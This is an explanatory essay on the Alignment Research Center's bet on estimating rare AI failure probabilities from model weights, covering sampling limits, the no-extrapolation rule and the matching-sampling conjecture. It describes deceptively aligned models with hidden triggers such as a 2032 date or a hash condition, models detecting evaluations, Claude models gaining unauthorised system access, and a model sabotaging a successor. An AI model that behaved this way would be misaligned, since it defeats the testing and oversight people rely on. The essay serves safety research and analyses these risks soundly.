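# Is fully mechanistic estimation of rare AI failures a tractable research bet?

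## Why rare failures escape testing

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often an AI model will do something harmful when the harm is too rare to show up in any test of practical size. Developers mostly test a model by running it on many inputs and counting the bad outputs. This works well for common faults but reveals very little about a fault that occurs once in ten million uses, and the largest AI services now handle far more uses than that every day. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, wants to replace the counting with a calculation that starts from the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do this calculation for a real model, and about whether less demanding methods would work well enough.

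### The failure probability

The problem has a short formal statement, which Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give in roughly these terms. A model M takes an input x and returns an output M(x). A distribution D is an exact recipe for drawing inputs at random. A catastrophe detector C is a classifier that looks at an output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The failure probability is then

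p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

or in words, the chance that the detector fires on the model's output for an input drawn from the stated distribution.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. A detector flags the action if it would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. ARC reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, so a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not qualify.

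The approach depends heavily on C, and nobody yet knows how to build a good one. C would need a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe, and a useful model would have to be able to do its work while almost never triggering it. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine the stronger model's suggestions, with extra time and the freedom to question the stronger model. The weaker system might miss a catastrophe that it cannot understand. It could also raise false alarms more often than real failures occur, in which case p would mostly measure the false alarms. ARC has put little work into this so far because it thinks it is more likely to fail at the estimation problem.

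If a detector existed, developers could run it on every output while the model is in use and block whatever it flags, but ARC's example assumes that this would cost too much. In some high-stakes situations, blocking an output could itself be catastrophic, because there is no safe action to fall back on. Monitoring of this kind is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests of new models before release, found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

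### What random sampling can measure

The obvious way to estimate p is random sampling (Monte Carlo), which means running the model on N inputs drawn from D and taking the fraction on which the detector fires.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 inputs and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. So the most the developer can say with 95% confidence is that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that fails once in 10 million inputs would show a failure in such a test only about 0.1% of the time. Over a billion uses, the same model would fail about 100 times.

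Rare failures can escape testing even when conditions in use match those in the test, because a model spends much longer in use than in training or testing. The Alignment Research Center points out that a constant failure rate can be low enough to go unnoticed throughout training but high enough to make a catastrophe likely eventually.

The size of the sampling error follows from the same set-up. Each run yields 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error, the typical size of the mistake as a multiple of the thing measured:

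relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN)).

For small p this is close to 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of failures in the test. A developer who wants an estimate accurate to within 10% therefore needs to see about a hundred failures.

| Failure probability p | Chance that 10,000 runs show any failure | Relative error after 10,000 runs | Runs needed for 10% relative error | Expected failures in a billion uses |
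|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.32 | 100 thousand | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 32 | 1 billion | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 320 | 100 billion | 1 |

In the third row, measuring the failure rate would take a test as large as the whole deployment. A test of ordinary size also doesn't help rank models that are all very safe by this measure. Wu and Hilton note that once p is far below 1/N, the sample average is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. To find the true probabilities in their own experiments, they ran about four billion random inputs for each combination of model and input distribution, which was feasible because the models were tiny. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which builds on their set-up, treats probabilities from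 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ as too small to estimate by plain sampling, and notes that large-scale use can make such events certain to happen eventually.

Real chatbots show this pattern, at least for less rare failures. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. The definition of p can cover this if the random choices count as part of the input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Their developers had trained the models to refuse such requests, and the test used no jailbreaks (wording designed to get round the refusal). When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly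 sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests had drawn at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The models' ranking also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B looking no worse than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on single answers but clearly worse after 10,000.

Some of that rise could come from errors by the automated classifier that judges the answers, since one mistaken verdict in 10,000 is enough to count a request as harmful. Such errors are unlikely to explain most of a jump from 1.6% to 74%, though. Either way, a handful of answers per request is a poor guide to how a model will behave across billions of requests from the public. Angell and colleagues calculate that a much smaller service, with a million queries a day and a harm rate of one in a million, would produce an average of one harmful output a day.

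### Why a failure that is rare in tests can be common in use

One failure in a billion is surely tolerable when the failure is a rude or mistaken answer. But the failure probability p depends on both the model and its input distribution, so p changes when the inputs change, even if the model stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call this change in inputs distribution shift, and Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, names it as the main reason to care about such tiny probabilities.

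In the simplest case, a model fails only under some particular condition. The failure probability is then the chance that the condition holds, multiplied by the chance of failure when it does. If the model always fails under the condition, and one test input in 10 million meets it, the failure rate on test inputs is 10⁻⁷, which would be hard to measure. If one live input in a hundred then meets the condition, the failure rate rises 100,000-fold.

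Ordinary users can trigger failures that testing missed by using a model in ways the testers did not consider. Hostile users can look for such failures on purpose, and may put more effort into the search than the developer did. Failures can also result from accidents of set-up, as in four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four were concentrated in cybersecurity tests from a single outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet although their instructions said they were in a simulation without it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, of which an automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the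 same four incidents and no others as serious. These counts don't give a failure rate, because the transcripts were a deliberately wide collection, not a random sample of any one kind of use.

A more troubling possibility is that the model fails only when it is not being tested. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and under test but is disposed to behave otherwise when conditions change. Hilton gives the example of a model that infers the current year from every input, does exactly what its developers want if the year is before 2032, and does something completely different if it is 2032. To see the failure in advance, a tester needs an input from which the model infers that 2032 has arrived. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles may not be enough, since a capable model could detect that the rest of the text does not fit. Without a convincing input, every test would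 come back clean, and the model would go wrong wherever it was running once 2032 came. In a harder version based on cryptography, the trigger is an input whose hash, a scrambled digest that is quick to compute and very hard to reverse, is a long string of zeros, so a tester could know precisely what the trigger was and still be unable to produce an example.

No one has shown that a deployed model is deceptively aligned in this sense, but models already have one ability it would require, which is telling tests from real use. In one evaluation, the UK institute (AISI) found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from deployment data when prompted, and it listed this among the important limitations of its results. AISI's later *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude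 Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In its coverage of the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 also relays that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently, so the 96% does not measure deception. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audit of the same model, in which a judge working from readings of the model's internal state concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction, which is what anyone relying on a clean test record most needs to know.

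The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that an estimate of p could capture a failure that tests cannot trigger, because the estimate needs only a distribution that contains some convincing examples, without anyone having to find one. In the 2032 case, Hilton suggests randomising whatever the testers cannot get right, such as the president's name and other details of the news. Nearly all the resulting articles would look fake to the model, but perhaps one in a trillion would not. Then p on that distribution would be tiny but above zero, and far smaller still for a benign model. This approach requires someone to choose a broad enough distribution, and ARC concedes that a model might fail only on an input that the testers neither know about nor could construct.

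### Three responses, and the group behind the first

ARC's approach is to deduce p from the model's weights, without ever treating observed behaviour as evidence about behaviour not yet observed. Other researchers still sample, but use the model's internals to steer the samples towards failures. For example, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) concentrates sampling on half-written outputs that look likely to end in the rare event. The third approach is to search harder for inputs on which the model fails, and to fit a statistical curve to the worst results to predict events rarer than any yet seen.

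Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. ARC also incubated ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous capabilities. That team became the separate organisation METR in 2023, while ARC kept the theoretical work. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* set out ARC's approach to estimating without sampling in 2022. ARC tried early versions on small language models in 2024, the year Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute. By October 2025 Hilton was describing a retreat to simpler networks and more basic theory. Christiano has since returned as executive director, with Hilton as vice-president of research, and in *Returning to ARC* he calls the agenda "an ambitious bet that attacks the core difficulties in alignment head-on". ARC's way of working suits a problem about worst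 cases, because it rejects an algorithm as soon as its researchers can tell a plausible story about how it would eventually fail, often before anyone has written any code. ARC accepts that this may lead it to miss methods that would work well on the models people actually build.

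## The case for never extrapolating from observed behaviour

ARC habitually rejects any method that has a plausible way to fail, and this leads to an unusually strict rule about evidence. Test results show how a model behaved on the tested inputs. Nearly everyone who relies on them assumes that the model behaves in much the same way on other inputs, and ARC wants to do without that assumption.

### Four inferences that the rule forbids

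ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never extrapolates from observed behaviour, but it has no formal definition of the word. The closest is in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a post by ARC's Michael Winer, who speaks only for himself in it. His rule is never to "assume the input-output behavior you haven't seen looks like" the behaviour you have seen, "for any object". The words "for any object" matter most, and Winer gives four examples of what they rule out.

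He first applies the rule to the model as a whole. If a model has a low loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) on 100 random inputs, the rule forbids concluding that its average loss is low. Ordinary testing relies on this inference, as do most published figures for a model's quality.

The rule also applies inside the model. A neural network computes in layers of units called neurons, and each neuron turns numbers from earlier layers into a new number, its activation. To understand a network, researchers often run some inputs through it and note which neurons' activations rise and fall together. If the activations of neuron A in layer 6 and neuron B in layer 8 do so on 100 inputs, the rule forbids concluding that they do so in general.

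Winer also applies the rule to samples drawn from a mechanistically calculated distribution. Someone might work out from the weights alone how the activations in layer 4 vary across inputs, draw 100 samples from that distribution, and run them through the rest of the network. If A and B are correlated on those samples, the rule still forbids concluding that they are correlated in general, because that conclusion extrapolates from 100 observed runs of the upper layers.

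The final example covers anything a researcher could build from the model. Even if the researcher derives an object of any complexity from the weights by entirely mechanistic steps, running it on 100 samples and taking the average output as its true average would break the rule.

Sampling from a calculated layer or a derived object is also banned, because a trigger can hide in either as easily as in the whole model. In Hilton's 2032 example, suppose that one neuron in layer 4 becomes active only when the model infers that 2032 has arrived, and that the later layers start the bad behaviour whenever this neuron is active. In a correctly calculated distribution of layer-4 activations, the neuron might be active one time in a trillion. Even 100 million draws from that distribution would almost certainly miss it, and the later layers would look harmless.

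The rule must also forbid sampling from objects derived from the model. The detector's verdict on the model's output, C(M(x)), is one such object, so a rule that allowed sampling from derived objects would allow ordinary random sampling. Forbidding such sampling also excludes hybrid estimators, which use a model's internals to steer sampling.

### One set of observations, two estimates

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes mechanistic estimation as deductive and sampling as inductive. Mechanistic estimation involves finding the reason an average has the value it does, whereas sampling only lets us infer that there must be some reason.

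The post illustrates this with a function that takes a string of n bits and returns a number. Mean propagation, a crude calculation that passes average values through the function one step at a time, gives an estimate of 0 for the average output. Someone then runs the function on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimator gives 1 as the average. A mechanistic estimator with no other information about the function's structure gives 100/2ⁿ. It counts the 100 checked outputs as 1 and leaves the others at 0, because nothing in the structure connects the checked inputs with the unchecked ones. For strings of 100 bits, this is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

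Both estimates come from the same formula. If there are N possible inputs and someone has checked m of them, then

estimate = (sum of the m observed outputs + (N − m) × g) / N,

where g is the average that the estimator assumes for the unchecked outputs. Sampling sets g equal to the observed average, so the whole expression comes out as the observed average. A mechanistic estimator takes g from an explanation of how the function works. In ARC's example g is 0 only because mean propagation gave 0. If mean propagation had given 0.5, the estimate would have been very slightly above 0.5.

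If the function returns 1 on every input, the mechanistic estimate is about as wrong as it could be. The sampling estimate is exactly right, and it is well justified if someone chose the 100 inputs at random, because a function that returned 1 on less than 97% of its inputs, and 0 on the rest, would pass 100 random checks less than 5% of the time. ARC accepts this error because it believes that a function that always returns 1 must have a short explanation for doing so, and that the estimator should give 1 only after receiving that explanation.

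The drawback looks worse in a safety setting. A catastrophe detector could fire on all 100 outputs that somebody checked, and the estimator would still put the failure probability near zero until it had a better explanation. No sensible developer would trust that number. But the rule applies only to the estimator, so a developer could also run ordinary tests and treat a conflict like this as a sign that the explanation is incomplete.

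Winer takes his own example from number theory. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(10) = +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, a little over a billion.

One way is to pick m of the numbers at random, work out λ for each, and divide the sum by m. Winer's mechanistic alternative assumes that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. Together, these assumptions set g to 0. The estimator can check the same m numbers, but it divides the sum by 2³⁰ instead of m. If 530 of 1,000 checked numbers have an even number of prime factors and 470 have an odd number, the sum is 60. Sampling then gives 0.06, and the mechanistic estimate is 0.00000006.

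The mechanistic estimate is much closer to the truth. Weisstein's (2003) entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, to which others have since added values, gives the running total of λ. The total is negative at every number from 906,488,081 to 10¹³ and never falls below −3,458,310 in that range, so the average at 2³⁰ lies between −0.0033 and 0. A random sample of 1,000 numbers is typically off by about 0.03, and reducing that error to 0.003 would take roughly 100,000 numbers. The assumption that g is 0 is at least that accurate and doesn't require checking any numbers.

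The same running total also shows that a pattern can hold for a long time and then fail. Pólya conjectured that the total is never positive beyond the number 1. According to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), the conjecture first fails at 906,150,257. All the exceptions up to 2³⁰ lie in a stretch of fewer than 340,000 numbers, so someone who tested the conjecture at 100 random points up to 2³⁰ would have about a 97% chance of finding no exception.

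### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

When Winer wrote his post in June 2026, mathematicians had already proved that λ averages out to zero in the long run. He noted that his independence assumption was unproven but "would follow from the Riemann Hypothesis", a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) certified it as correct the next day.

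The theorem supports Winer less than his footnote suggests. Chinis (2021), in *Siegel Zeros and Sarnak's Conjecture*, explains that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every ε > 0, the sum of λ up to x grows no faster than x^(1/2 + ε). Independent coin flips would give a total of roughly that size.

A different conjecture, due to Chowla, concerns whether the separate values behave independently. Chowla conjectured that for any k distinct shifts h₁, …, hₖ, the average of the product λ(n + h₁) ⋯ λ(n + hₖ) tends to zero. OpenAI has proved the conjecture for pairs. *Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture* (Wang and Yi, 2026) states this result as the average of λ(n)λ(n + 1) tending to zero. The conjecture remains open for three or more values, according to *Improved bounds for the binary Chowla conjecture* (Lichtman, 2026).

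The values of λ are not fully independent. Doubling a number adds exactly one prime factor, so λ(2n) is always −λ(n), and anyone who knows λ(n) can deduce λ(2n), λ(4n) and so on without checking them. The no-extrapolation rule allows this inference because it follows from how the function works, not from an assumption that unseen values resemble the seen one.

Winer's estimator depends more on the size of the total than on independence, so the new theorem supports setting g to zero over long ranges. But the theorem describes long-run growth and gives no figure for 2³⁰, where the evidence is still the direct computation.

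Winer concedes that an estimator of this kind "could have terrible performance" if its assumptions are wrong. ARC claims that whenever such an assumption fails, some argument accounts for the failure, and that someone could give the estimator this argument as part of its explanation. Winer calls the underlying belief, that strange behaviour always has a structural reason, the No-Coincidence Principle. The case for relying on explanations depends heavily on this principle, and one well-behaved function from number theory is weak evidence that it holds for neural networks.

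### Random inspection and pieces that cannot conspire

The rule doesn't forbid running a model or choosing inputs at random. In 2025 ARC suggested recognising a deductive method by its avoidance of random sampling, but warned that this was not entirely correct. Winer explains that in the Liouville example, the m numbers to check could be 1 to m or chosen at random, and the estimate is mechanistic either way. Researchers may choose at random which parts of a system to examine more closely, as long as they don't assume that the rest of the system looks the same.

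Winer also associates mechanistic methods with breaking "a big, terrifying object" into pieces that cannot conspire. He suspects this second property is much weaker than the rule. Examining the model one neuron at a time is not enough, he argues, even though a single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, because deception, like other kinds of thinking, lies in how the parts interact. In practice, he therefore asks for pieces that are simple, so that none is dangerous alone, and independent, so that they cannot coordinate. A neuron's response to the preceding activations is simple enough, but it is correlated with the responses of other neurons and with the same neuron's responses to other inputs.

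The Liouville estimate shows how much the assumption of independence matters. It adds up about a billion terms, each +1 or −1. The total is typically about 33,000 in size, roughly the square root of the number of terms, if the terms are uncorrelated, but about a billion if they all have the same sign.

ARC has an example closer to AI safety, in which a catastrophe detector fires only when a model's output meets three separate conditions. Each condition is met one time in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the failure probability is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by direct sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million.

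Measuring the conditions by sampling would break Winer's rule, since it extrapolates the behaviour of each one. A fully mechanistic method would have to deduce their probabilities too. The example also shows how large an error a conspiracy could cause. If the model's internals made the three conditions occur together, the failure probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Measuring each condition separately would not reveal this, because the three individual probabilities would be unchanged.

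Winer uses "independent" to mean subjectively uncorrelated, which is weaker than statistical independence. Two quantities are subjectively uncorrelated when a smart gambler with limited computing power would not change a bet on one after learning the other. Many of ARC's algorithms build their final estimate from terms that are uncorrelated in this sense. A model could still contain coordination that the gambler would miss, so the method is only as good as the explanation of the model's structure.

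### The argument from deception

The main reason for such a strict rule is that the process that produces AI models selects for good observed behaviour. Training adjusts a model's weights so that its outputs score better on a great many examples. Developers then test the model, fix the faults they find, and release a version that passes. By that point, good observed behaviour is close to guaranteed.

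A model that behaves well everywhere would survive such a process, but so would one that behaves well on anything resembling training or a test and is disposed to behave differently elsewhere. The second kind need not involve any intention to deceive. Developers can only fix the faults they see, so the faults that remain will tend to be ones that tests don't reveal. A deceptively aligned model is the extreme case, because it could recognise a test and adjust its behaviour to pass.

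Bayes' rule shows how little a clean test record then proves. The odds that a model is deceptive rather than safe change as follows:

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(clean record if deceptive) / P(clean record if safe).

A safe model produces a clean record, and so does a deceptive model that reliably recognises tests. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and testing doesn't change the odds that the model is deceptive, whether the developer ran 100 tests or 100 million. By contrast, a model with an ordinary fault that makes it fail at random on one input in a thousand has only about a 0.0045% chance of getting through 10,000 runs without a failure. A clean record of that length cuts the odds of such a fault by a factor of about 22,000.

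The argument also applies to a model's parts, because training adjusted the weights in all of them. A component that looks harmless on the inputs researchers tried may look that way for the same reason the whole model does. Winer therefore refuses to trust observed behaviour at any level, including the behaviour of objects calculated from the model.

However, this argument has a gap, because a deceptive model can get round a test that differs from real use but not a fair random sample of real use. As long as the inputs are drawn at random from a distribution, clean runs limit the failure rate on that distribution however the model's weights are arranged. ARC acknowledges that random samples are representative with high probability, and describes sampling as a really powerful tool for that reason.

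So the argument from deception is a reason not to assume that results on test inputs hold for other inputs. It doesn't show that random sampling gives wrong answers about the distribution it samples from. The problem with sampling for rare failures is the number of samples it needs, whether or not the model is deceptive.

A developer could accept all this and still use samples wherever they are informative, as hybrid estimators try to do. The 2025 post also gives efficiency as a reason for the strict version. ARC expects that an estimator that never extrapolates, but at least matches sampling on every network, would do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The argument from deception doesn't establish this prediction about algorithms.

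### Why induction works elsewhere

People routinely use what they have observed to predict what they haven't, and they usually succeed. Engineers test a few steel beams and trust the rest of the batch. Drug companies try a medicine on thousands of patients before doctors prescribe it to millions. Machine-learning researchers test their models on examples held back from training, and the results are often a fair guide to how the models later do on similar examples. A rule against extrapolating from observed behaviour seems to discard most of what anyone knows about AI models.

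Winer answers that a trained model is unusual because training has heavily optimised its parameters "to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us", while "the parameters of nature haven't" been through anything similar. A load test is good evidence of a steel beam's strength partly because nobody selected the beam from billions of variants for doing well in that test.

Winer uses this distinction to decide where sampling is acceptable. No one can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. He accepts samples as a source for such facts, provided that the understanding of the model itself stays mechanistic.

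Like the steel beams, the Liouville function wasn't designed to pass a test, so sampling it is safe, though inefficient. Winer's example shows how to avoid extrapolating from observed behaviour, but the reason to avoid it has to come from how training works.

His distinction between models and nature does not always hold, either. He makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Hostile users are a similar problem, because they choose inputs to cause failures and can change tactics once a developer has measured what they do. Many of a model's other faults are not hidden. A model that gets one sum in a thousand wrong does not tend to make fewer mistakes when someone is checking, and sampling measures that rate well.

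Winer's reply is therefore most convincing for the failures ARC worries about most, where the model may behave differently when it is being tested. For ordinary faults, following the strict rule means discarding good evidence for little benefit.

### Training the model to lower the estimate

ARC wants to use the estimate in training as well as in safety reports. In a scheme it sketched in 2025, a developer builds a catastrophe detector C, then trains the input distribution D to maximize the failure probability while training the model M to minimize it. Maximizing the probability concentrates D on inputs where M is likely to fail. This is a form of adversarial training, which improves a model by training it on the inputs it handles worst.

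Random sampling works badly here because training can correct only the failures that appear in the samples. If failures are rare, almost every round of training will contain none, and those rounds will not make the model safer. A mechanistic estimate of the failure probability could be above zero even if no one has ever seen the model fail, which would give training something to reduce in every round.

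Winer describes a fuller version of the plan. Developers would watch the model during training, record new structure as it forms, and turn the record into an explanation for the estimator. The estimator would use this explanation and a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. Winer also counts indirect routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging its successor's training and the successor then attempting a coup.

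The detector is one weak point, as ARC says, and training would reward a model smarter than C for finding catastrophic outputs that C rates as harmless. The estimator is another, because the argument from deception also applies to the estimate. Training a model to have a low estimate could make it safer, or it could change the model in some way that makes the estimator wrong.

Winer's plan therefore calls for an estimator that stays accurate under this pressure, and he thinks that building one requires watching the training process. He hopes that whenever the model learns a new fact, the explanation will incorporate it too. The estimate would then reflect a harmful plan even if the plan depended on chemistry that no human knew. He also writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a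 huge red flag".

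## The standard of matching random sampling at equal cost

A mechanistic estimate can obey the no-extrapolation rule and still be useless. An estimator that always returned zero would never extrapolate, but it would be uninformative, and one that ran for a billion years would be too slow to use. For a long time ARC had no benchmark for whether an estimate was good enough. In 2025 it began comparing mechanistic estimates with random sampling given the same computing time. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling if it is given a suitable explanation of the network.

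### What the estimator must achieve

In its first statement of the principle, ARC treats the model and the catastrophe detector as one function, M(θ, x), where θ is the parameters and x is a string of random bits. The average output over all x is then the failure probability. M can begin with a generative model that turns the random bits into realistic inputs.

Write μ for the true average output and V for the variance of the output over random x. ARC conjectures that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every setting of θ, there is an explanation π with which G meets these conditions at every tolerance ε > 0:

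- G runs in time of order 1/ε² forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the network on one input.
- (G(θ, π, ε) − μ)² ≤ ε²V.
- G is mechanistic.

The time limit and the error limit both come from random sampling. Averaging N random runs takes N forward passes and has an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of a single output. Setting N = 1/ε² gives a time limit of 1/ε² forward passes and a squared error limit of ε²V. At ε = 0.01, the estimator can run for about the time of 10,000 forward passes, and its error can be at most a hundredth of the standard deviation of a single output.

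The same estimator has to work for every network with a given architecture, so anything specific to one network must come from its weights θ or from the explanation π. π can be longer than θ by at most a constant factor. ARC sets this limit partly because it hopes to learn π alongside θ, which would be slow if π were much larger. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain far more structure than its own size.

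### Explanations that contain the answer

ARC doesn't endorse this first version, because a trivial explanation satisfies it. If π is just the number μ, then π is very short, the estimator only has to copy it, and the error is zero. Only the word "mechanistic" could rule this out, and it is undefined.

ARC's repair gives the network a second input, a context c, so that the function becomes M(θ, c, x). The estimator receives c and must estimate μ(c), the average output over x in that context. The explanation may depend on θ but not on c, which somebody then draws at random. The error condition becomes

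average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))² ≤ ε² × average over c of V(c).

For an AI engineering assistant, c might be the type of project and x all the other details of the request. An explanation that listed the answers would need one entry per context. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many to list in an explanation the size of any real model. But a large model's explanation could list all of the roughly one million values of a 20-bit context, so the repair works only when there are very many contexts. ARC thinks a real understanding of a network's structure should help answer many kinds of questions about it, as long as nobody has chosen the questions to be hard.

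The estimator has to be accurate on average over contexts c, but not for every c. ARC points out that c could be the code of a program that the network then runs on x. Accuracy for every c would therefore require predicting even the hardest-to-predict program, with no advice about it.

This concession matters for safety because an estimator could meet the standard while missing a context in which the model always fails. Suppose a model fails on about one input in 10,000 in ordinary contexts, and always fails in one context in a billion. With 10,000 forward passes, the permitted average squared error is about 10⁻⁸. Missing the bad context entirely would add only 10⁻⁹ to that average.

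### Building the explanation during training

In the context version, ARC conjectures only that a good explanation exists, which doesn't help a developer who can't find it. ARC therefore also has a "train and explain" version. A training algorithm takes a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the random choice of training data, and returns the parameters θ. ARC conjectures that for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that takes the same seed, returns π, and runs in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error condition is the same as before, except that it averages over s as well as c.

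The explaining algorithm would run in parallel with training and add to π as structure forms in the weights. If it took as long as training, the cost of producing a model would double, which ARC calls a small price for avoiding catastrophe. But the conjecture would also allow an explaining algorithm that took 1,000 times as long as training, and few developers would pay for that.

An estimator that starts from the finished weights might fail however much compute it uses. Hilton notes that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a network contains a backdoor, a hidden trigger for different behaviour, so the estimator may need advice that identifies it. Winer, also of ARC, adds that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this,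 its structure could be recorded only while it was forming.

The context version is the extreme case of "train and explain" in which the training and explaining algorithms both have unlimited computing power. Training can then find the worst possible θ, and the explaining algorithm can find the most helpful π. ARC expects the principle to hold between these extremes too, as long as the explaining algorithm has the same time and memory limits as the training algorithm.

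One of several other versions of this standard removes ε by having the network process m inputs at once and return the average of the m outputs, which has variance V/m. Matching one run of this larger network amounts to matching m runs of the original. This version is almost equivalent to the one with ε, but it needs a single estimator that works for every m.

In another case, M is a universal machine that runs any program θ for up to a million steps. Any architecture can be rewritten as a program for such a machine, so an estimator for this case would establish the principle for every architecture. ARC also considers random programs where the estimator is given no explanation. The estimator would then have to search for structure on its own and, given enough time, converge on the right answer for every program. ARC calls this an arguably bold claim.

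ARC's researchers also differ in which methods they compare mechanistic estimation against. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that a mechanistic method with access to the training history can match any estimation procedure. If so, such a method could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. Hilton says that the strongest forms of the principle must beat every sampling method, including importance sampling. For rare failures, this is much more demanding than beating plain random sampling, which hardly ever finds one.

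### The circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs

ARC thinks deduction can keep up with random sampling because, if the true average differs from a naive calculation by more than chance allows, something in the network's structure must be responsible, and an explanation can describe it.

ARC considers a circuit that takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. Mean propagation predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Detecting this difference by random sampling takes about 10,000 runs, which bring the typical sampling error down to 0.005, half the difference. Chance is not a credible explanation for the difference. If the circuit's 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin flips, their average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the actual difference is more than 20 trillion times larger.

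The cause might be that different parts of the circuit reuse the same input bit. ARC's small example is (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), which returns 1 only when all three bits are 1, so its average is 1/8. Mean propagation treats the two brackets as independent and multiplies 1/4 by 1/4 to get 1/16. An explanation that records the shared x₂ would let the estimator correct the error without running the circuit.

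Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output. The circuit then has only 1,024 effectively different inputs, and returns 1 on about 502 of them. That would be an unremarkable number of heads in 1,024 coin flips, where the share of heads typically differs from a half by 1.6 percentage points. There is no deeper reason for the number 502, and the explanation needs to contain only the fact that the other 90 bits make no difference. The estimator can then get the exact average by running the circuit once for each setting of the first 10 bits.

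This respects the no-extrapolation rule, even though each run determines the output for 2⁹⁰ inputs. The estimator applies the result to those inputs because the explanation gives a reason their outputs must agree, not because they agreed in a sample.

If there isn't time for all 1,024 checks, the estimator does as many as it can and counts each of the others as 0.5. With m checks out of K settings, and outputs that behave like coin flips, the expected squared error is (K − m)/(4K²), compared with 1/(4m) for random sampling. For K = 1,024, the typical errors are:

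| Runs of the circuit | Random sampling | Checking different settings |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.015 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0 |

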